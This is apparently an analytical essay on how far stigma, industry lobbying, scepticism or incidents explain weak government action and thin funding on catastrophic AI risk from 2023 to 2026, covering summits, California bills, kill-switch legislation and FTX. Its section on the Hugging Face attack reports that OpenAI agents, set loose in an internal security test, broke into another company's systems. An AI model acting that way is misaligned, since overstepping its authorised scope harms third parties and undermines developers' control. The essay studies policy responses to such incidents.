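On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the US House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI and American power with company executives and academics. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article reposted by the office of Rep. Dave Min. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits and feared that in ten years "the house is on fire".

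Crane's question is the clearest sign that a member of either party can now raise the subject in public. He asked it in front of colleagues and reporters, and he belongs to the same party as the president, who opposes slowing AI down. But a question commits a politician to less than a signature does. Richard Blumenthal had also spoken seriously of human extinction at a Senate hearing nearly three years earlier, so the subject was not new to Congress.

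Most of the members quoted had other worries, and asked about fake pornographic images, AI's energy use, the military's use of AI in the war with Iran, and government staff who put sensitive data into chatbots. Dave Min, a Democrat from California, feared "a revolution on our hands", but he was talking about effects his constituents would soon feel. The headline's reference to fears of "destruction" gives Crane's question more prominence than it had in the discussion. Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, approvingly compared a company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

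The article also mentions that many members worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it appeared able to break into major institutions. We therefore can't tell whether members spoke openly because the subject had become more respectable or because they had just received concrete new evidence.

Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members that he doubted AI would be fatal: "I don't think it's going to kill us." He then said that the federal government should seriously fund AI safety research because we need to know much more about how the models work. A legislator who agreed with him could be sceptical about extinction and still vote to fund the research.

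## What happened to policy and funding

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly called catastrophic risk from AI serious and then mostly settled for voluntary commitments. Officials have cited economic growth, foreign competition or the flaws of a particular bill as their reasons. A politician who avoided the subject out of embarrassment would probably not say so in an official document, so we need to compare the stated reasons with what the same people did before and afterwards.

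### The summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The warnings of spring 2023 soon came up in the British Parliament. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in a debate on data protection and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones dismissed the government's existing plans as "toothless exhortation". Collins's speech connects a warning to what a politician said, but it doesn't show that the warning affected any decision.

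In November 2023 the UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and mentioned "unintended issues of control". According to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the agreement would help protect the long-term future of "our children and grandchildren".

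Talk of AI catastrophe probably did not carry a strong stigma among diplomats, since 28 governments signed a declaration that mentioned it. But the declaration left out the word "extinction", and signing obliged them to do little. They endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and promised to cooperate on research and meet again, but did not commit to any law.

The emphasis on safety began to fade before Donald Trump returned to office. According to the trade body techUK (2024), Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, told an industry audience at its event in May 2024 that the next summit, in Seoul, would widen the focus from mainly safety to safety, innovation and inclusion.

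The break became public in Paris on 11 February 2025, when US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. In the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he makes four main points, none of which is that advanced AI can't be dangerous: American AI should remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs.

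Vance also said that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a line that The Spectator's *Read* placed above its transcript of the speech. The line is ridicule because it describes the people who worry and not the risk, but it was a small part of a speech in which Vance gave many reasons for his position.

General opposition to regulation explains the speech better than stigma or doubt about extinction. Vance also attacked the European Union's privacy law and its Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and neither concerns superintelligence. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised him for rejecting risk-averse regulation as such. Competition was the other obvious motive, because Vance promised that the most powerful systems would be built in America with American chips.

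The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, but for different reasons. The British government complained that the declaration didn't deal adequately with national security, which suggests that it didn't dismiss the dangers of AI.

### The veto of SB 1047

The first serious attempt in the United States at a binding law on catastrophic AI risk was California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024. Developers of the largest models would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). They could also have been liable for harm. The bill covered "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile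 AI Bill*, 2024).

The bill is a good place to look for stigma by association because it had close ties to people known for extinction warnings. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement, helped draft the bill. Bareis and colleagues call the bill's framing "distinctly alarmist" and quote a passage about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He also disagreed with people who say there is no problem to solve.

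Governor Gavin Newsom objected to how California's SB 1047 addressed AI risk. The bill applied only to models that were very expensive to train, and he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It would also have held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, and contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had just signed on "specific, known risks". This last objection is a form of scepticism, since he doubted that anyone yet had enough evidence to design the right law.

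Industry lobbying is a strong alternative explanation for Newsom's veto. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill, and Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But this doesn't prove that the companies' opposition decided the matter, because a governor could worry about the industry without being lobbied.

Newsom's next decision helps to separate these explanations. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Like the vetoed bill, it selects models by the computing used to train them, so that threshold can't have been a decisive objection. But it doesn't require companies to be able to shut their models down, and it burdens them much less. Newsom would not have signed it if talk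 of catastrophe embarrassed him, but he might well have if he was worried about the cost to the industry. He could reply that experts he convened after the veto had by then supplied the evidence he wanted.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The government said the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that censorship and regulation had been used under the guise of national security.

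Outsiders quickly linked the British decision to Vance's speech. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, praised the speech for moving beyond safety and cited the new British name as a sign that other nations wanted to "reframe the conversation". The timing fits, but Richards only asserts the link, and Donelan had begun to widen the subject nine months earlier, under a different government.

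Some evidence suggests that British ministers still took advanced AI seriously. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) reports, from documents obtained through a freedom of information request, that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, personally explained the renaming to Anthropic. On 10 February, the day before Vance spoke, he also asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a further discussion of artificial general intelligence.

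The word "safety" may nevertheless have become a liability for a reason unrelated to extinction. In Paris, Vance moved directly from AI to European rules on misinformation, which he presented as censorship. Lutnick made the same complaint, and the British government ruled out work on free speech. If the word lost respectability because people linked it with policing opinions, that was stigma by association with content moderation, not with the people critics call doomers. None of these officials said that the new names were meant to win support for the old work.

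Some commentators think officials simply doubted the danger. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, published in July 2025 by the Washington think tank Brookings, asserted that policymakers tend to dismiss existential risk as "overblown and speculative". It didn't quote any policymakers, so this claim rests on Brookings' own impression. The paper welcomed the shift in Paris, arguing that resources were scarce and other harms were more urgent. Brookings disclosed that Meta is one of its donors.

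The commentary expressed ordinary scepticism, on the grounds that progress seemed to be slowing and there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. That premise looked much weaker by December 2026, when Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the leading models as writing their own internal code. If officials shared these doubts in 2025, the events of 2026 should have changed some of their minds.

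### Who meets ministers

Companies also have far more access to government than campaigners do, which could explain weak regulation even without stigma. For their comparison of campaigns, lgonza and a co-author searched official British disclosures from October 2024 to December 2025. They counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI, the campaign they favour.

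Other counts show a similar pattern. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* covers the Labour government's first six months. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *شركات التكنولوجيا... نفوذ سياسي في بريطانيا* summarises a count by the Guardian. europeanpowell, who advised on research by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, reports the group's figures in *Zoned by the Applicants*. For Brussels, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

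| Whose meetings | Period | With industry | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ministers, on AI | October 2024 to December 2025 | at least 530 | about 1 with ControlAI |
| British ministers, with technology firms and their lobby groups | two years to October 2025 | at least 639 | 75 with campaigners for children's online safety |
| British ministers and senior officials, with five large firms and two lobby groups | July to December 2024 | 161 | not counted |
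| British ministers, on data centres | July 2024 to June 2026 | businesses were 79% of the organisations present | academics were 3% |
| Senior European Commission officials, on AI | 2023 | 84 | 12 with civil society, 1 with academics |

The figure of 530 leaves out meetings with MPs and political advisers, who don't have to declare them, so lgonza calls it a lower bound. Journalists needed a year of freedom of information requests to confirm that one adviser to the prime minister had met six large technology companies, according to Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*.

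Some of the counts could also be too high. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's published records for early 2025 (DSIT, 2025) list each organisation in its own row, even where the date and purpose are identical, so anyone who counts rows may count a single meeting several times. For example, Anthropic, the chipmaker AMD and Microsoft each have a row for 6 January about the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

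The figures for that department don't quite match either. lgonza reports 314 industry meetings, 28 non-industry voices, and a ratio of 8.7 to 1, but 314 divided by 28 is about 11. The ratio may leave out some of the meetings. The imbalance is large in both cases.

The main difficulty is that a meeting about AI may not be about risk. Kyle and Anthropic discussed energy and future summits, and a minister might meet a company to buy its software. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back* reported that when critics raised his contacts with technology firms, Kyle said, "That's how you deliver value for the public". "The industry" also includes Anthropic, whose chief executive warns of catastrophe. ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament, so one would expect it to have few meetings with ministers.

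The European case shows that access doesn't guarantee success. Industry had seven times as many of these meetings as civil society in 2023, yet the European Union adopted its AI Act the following year, though the companies may have weakened it, as Kayser-Bril suspects.

Jobs for former ministers are another channel of influence. *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026) reports that Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and that the former chancellor George Osborne works for OpenAI. Sunak is not allowed to lobby the government for Anthropic, and says he gives his earnings to charity. The one-line meeting purposes that ministers publish can't show that access changed a decision. Showing that would require minutes in which a company asks for a change and a later draft in which the minister makes it.

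### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company where developers store and share AI models and code, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI had instructed them to look for ways to exploit security flaws for an internal test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

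Members of Congress responded within two days. On 23 July the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. A bipartisan group of six representatives also proposed compulsory security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Lieu said his bill was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm".

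Under Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million from outside users in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

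The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI had not released the model involved, and the break-in began during a test. The attack evidently prompted Lieu and Moran to act, but it had less influence on the bill's contents.

Several similar proposals predated the attack. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had suggested compulsory government testing. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had circulated a draft law in June, which they later developed into the FRONTIER Act. In April, Obernolte and Lieu had combined more than 20 earlier proposals in one bill. The attack made the case for such laws easier to explain, and Warner promptly called the attack "precisely why we need secure testing".

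In September, Republican senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring an emergency off switch for AI, but another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it (Mark 2026, *AI kill switch bill is dead*). The headline is too strong, since the Senate could still consider the bill in the ordinary way. The delay is also weak evidence about opinion, because a single senator's objection is enough to prevent unanimous consent. Paul is a libertarian who opposes federal regulation on many subjects, which is enough to explain his objection.

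### Trump and the voluntary accord

President Trump took the opposite view to Kennedy's. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord relies mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors, an approach Trump calls "self-policing", but leaves open the possibility of later regulation.

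Stigma is a poor explanation for his position. He put superintelligence in the title of a White House document, beside several executives who have warned that it could be disastrous. The Associated Press attributes his reluctance to his view that the industry is critical for global competition and drives the stock market. That view is compatible with any belief about extinction. For example, a president could think the risk is 5% and still decide that losing to China would be worse.

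The summer's incidents probably helped bring about the accord, since Trump had shown little interest in outside auditors before then. The accord may also have appealed to the companies as an alternative to legislation. Both explanations are inferred from timing, and neither the president nor the executives have an incentive to confirm the second.

### After the midterm elections

AI's low salience explains much of the earlier inaction, but that explanation became weaker in November. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

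But the exit poll question combined two subjects. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, and someone who objects to a noisy building or a higher electricity bill may never have thought about loss of control. The poll therefore shows that AI in some form has become an electoral issue, but not that catastrophic risk has. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, claimed that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, but this figure comes from its own polling (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

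More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and assess the causes of AI malfunctions, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The word "safety" evidently did not deter Republicans such as Moran, one of the caucus's three chairs, from joining.

The caucus's title also includes "innovation", the word politicians add to make safety acceptable. Britain's Seoul agenda and the American institute's new name included it too.

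Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI by early December, and its members disagreed about several practical matters. The most important was whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding certain new obligations for developers. Trahan now wants to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte has not agreed. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders also opposed a special panel on AI because they wanted to keep the subject for their own committees.

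Trump is the largest obstacle to AI legislation. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats could match their proposals to a framework the White House published in March, which covered children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education. A law limited to those five subjects could leave out the risk of losing control of AI.

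Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, has gone furthest in the other direction. In the first week of December he told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say we can't control, and called AI a national emergency. He doesn't appear to fear ridicule, but he has long held unpopular positions, so his example doesn't show that a more cautious colleague would feel as free to speak out.

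### Whether the incidents achieved more than the warnings

Two bipartisan bills followed the attack on Hugging Face within two days, which had not happened after any earlier warning. This is the best reason to think the attack made American legislators more receptive than any message had. That conclusion also fits Engagious's dial tests and how the comet impacts on Jupiter affected asteroid research.

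However, the people who acted first had often heard the warnings already. Lieu signed the 2023 extinction statement, and lgonza says he was then the only sitting legislator in the world to have done so. He already thought AI could be catastrophic. The attack gave him an example and probably made it easier to find a Republican co-sponsor.

Interest in Congress was also growing before July. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, written before OpenAI's disclosure, reports that 40 members had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control by the summer of 2026. It says the number was a "handful" in early 2023 and doubled about every five and a half months. Those figures can't both describe the whole period, because growth from five members to 40 in almost three and a half years is three doublings, or one every 13 or 14 months. The number was rising at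 either rate, so some of the later increase would have happened without the attack.

In Britain, messaging led to a proposal similar to Lieu's without such an incident. In March 2026, four months before the attack that prompted Lieu's bill, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, to a government bill on cyber security. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require a report that considers superintelligence as a threat. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Parliament had not considered the amendment by early May, and neither it nor Lieu's bill had yet become law.

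Too many shocks also occurred in 2026 to isolate the effect of any one. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed members of Congress in the spring. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and in November a series of outages disrupted email, air travel and banking. The Trump administration says the outages were unconnected, but they added to public worry about dependence on technology.

Nat Purser, who directs US policy at a group that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about a federal law than she had been a year earlier. She credited a more engaged public and aggressive lawmaking by the states. Her explanation includes incidents only indirectly, through their effect on voters.

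A researcher could help answer this by recording every public statement about loss of control by a member of Congress, week by week, from 2023. If the attack changed minds, the number of members raising the subject for the first time should rise above the earlier trend after 21 July. If it only gave existing supporters something to say, most of the new statements should come from members like Lieu. The same method could compare the attack with the pause letter and the extinction statement.

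### Money for AI safety

Funding offers a separate test of whether stigma holds back work on AI risk, because donors can give quietly and do not have to defend their decisions to voters. But the record is incomplete, and donors seldom explain publicly why they rejected an applicant.

In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, while Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Both governments had signed the Bletchley declaration, so a shared stigma can't explain a difference of more than tenfold. The British prime minister had made the subject a personal priority, while an American agency had to compete for money in a divided Congress.

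The largest charitable funder of AI safety has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gave about $50 million in 2023. The field has therefore depended heavily on one donor, which is closely linked to effective altruism. Stigma could explain this dependence if other donors stayed away because of that link. Alternatively, few other donors may have believed the risk was large, or they may have seen that a rich foundation was already paying for the work.

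AI safety governance remains a small field. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts about 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people in it, while the United Nations has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations to its climate process. Age explains part of the difference, since most of the AI organisations are less than five years old and the climate convention dates from 1992.

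The essay also criticises American AI governance for having about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and blames status and donors' preferences. The usual argument for funding research over advocacy is that bad advocacy can do harm, such as making AI a partisan issue or helping to pass a flawed law. A donor could believe this without fearing embarrassment. The same donors pay for research on extinction, so belief in that risk can't be what puts them off advocacy. At most, they may be wary of expressing it loudly.

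The Center for AI Policy, one of the few groups that lobbied in Washington on catastrophic risk, failed to find enough funding. The essay's author, who runs a similar organisation, thought its strategy was sound and says he doesn't know why donors refused. Reputation may have been a factor, or donors may have doubted that the group was effective. We would need a donor's own account to call this an effect of stigma.

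At least some donors will now fund blunter messages. In December 2026 a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, and its demand is more radical than anything in the 2023 extinction statement.

### The collapse of FTX

The largest blow to funding was a fraud unrelated to AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's best-known donors. His FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million by September 2022 to causes including AI safety and pandemic prevention. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

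The loss of this money is well documented, and it would have happened regardless of what people thought of effective altruism. Groups that had planned around a promised grant had to find another donor or shrink, so a fall in their budgets after 2022 is not evidence of stigma.

The damage to reputation is harder to trace. Critics had a new reason to distrust the movement, since its most famous donor had stolen from customers while promising to do good. Some extended that distrust to AI safety. This is a fairly clear case of stigma by association, because Bankman-Fried's honesty has no bearing on whether people can control a superintelligence. But anyone who had valued the movement's judgement of people and evidence could reasonably value that judgement less because the movement had trusted him.

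The scandal's effect on funding and political support is almost impossible to measure from totals, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy and interest in every aspect of AI then soared. The arrival of new donors and officials would hide the loss of any whom the scandal drove away. A better test would compare organisations that never received money from FTX, grouped by how openly they identified with effective altruism. If those with open ties lost more donors after the scandal than similar organisations without such ties, reputational damage would be a likely cause.
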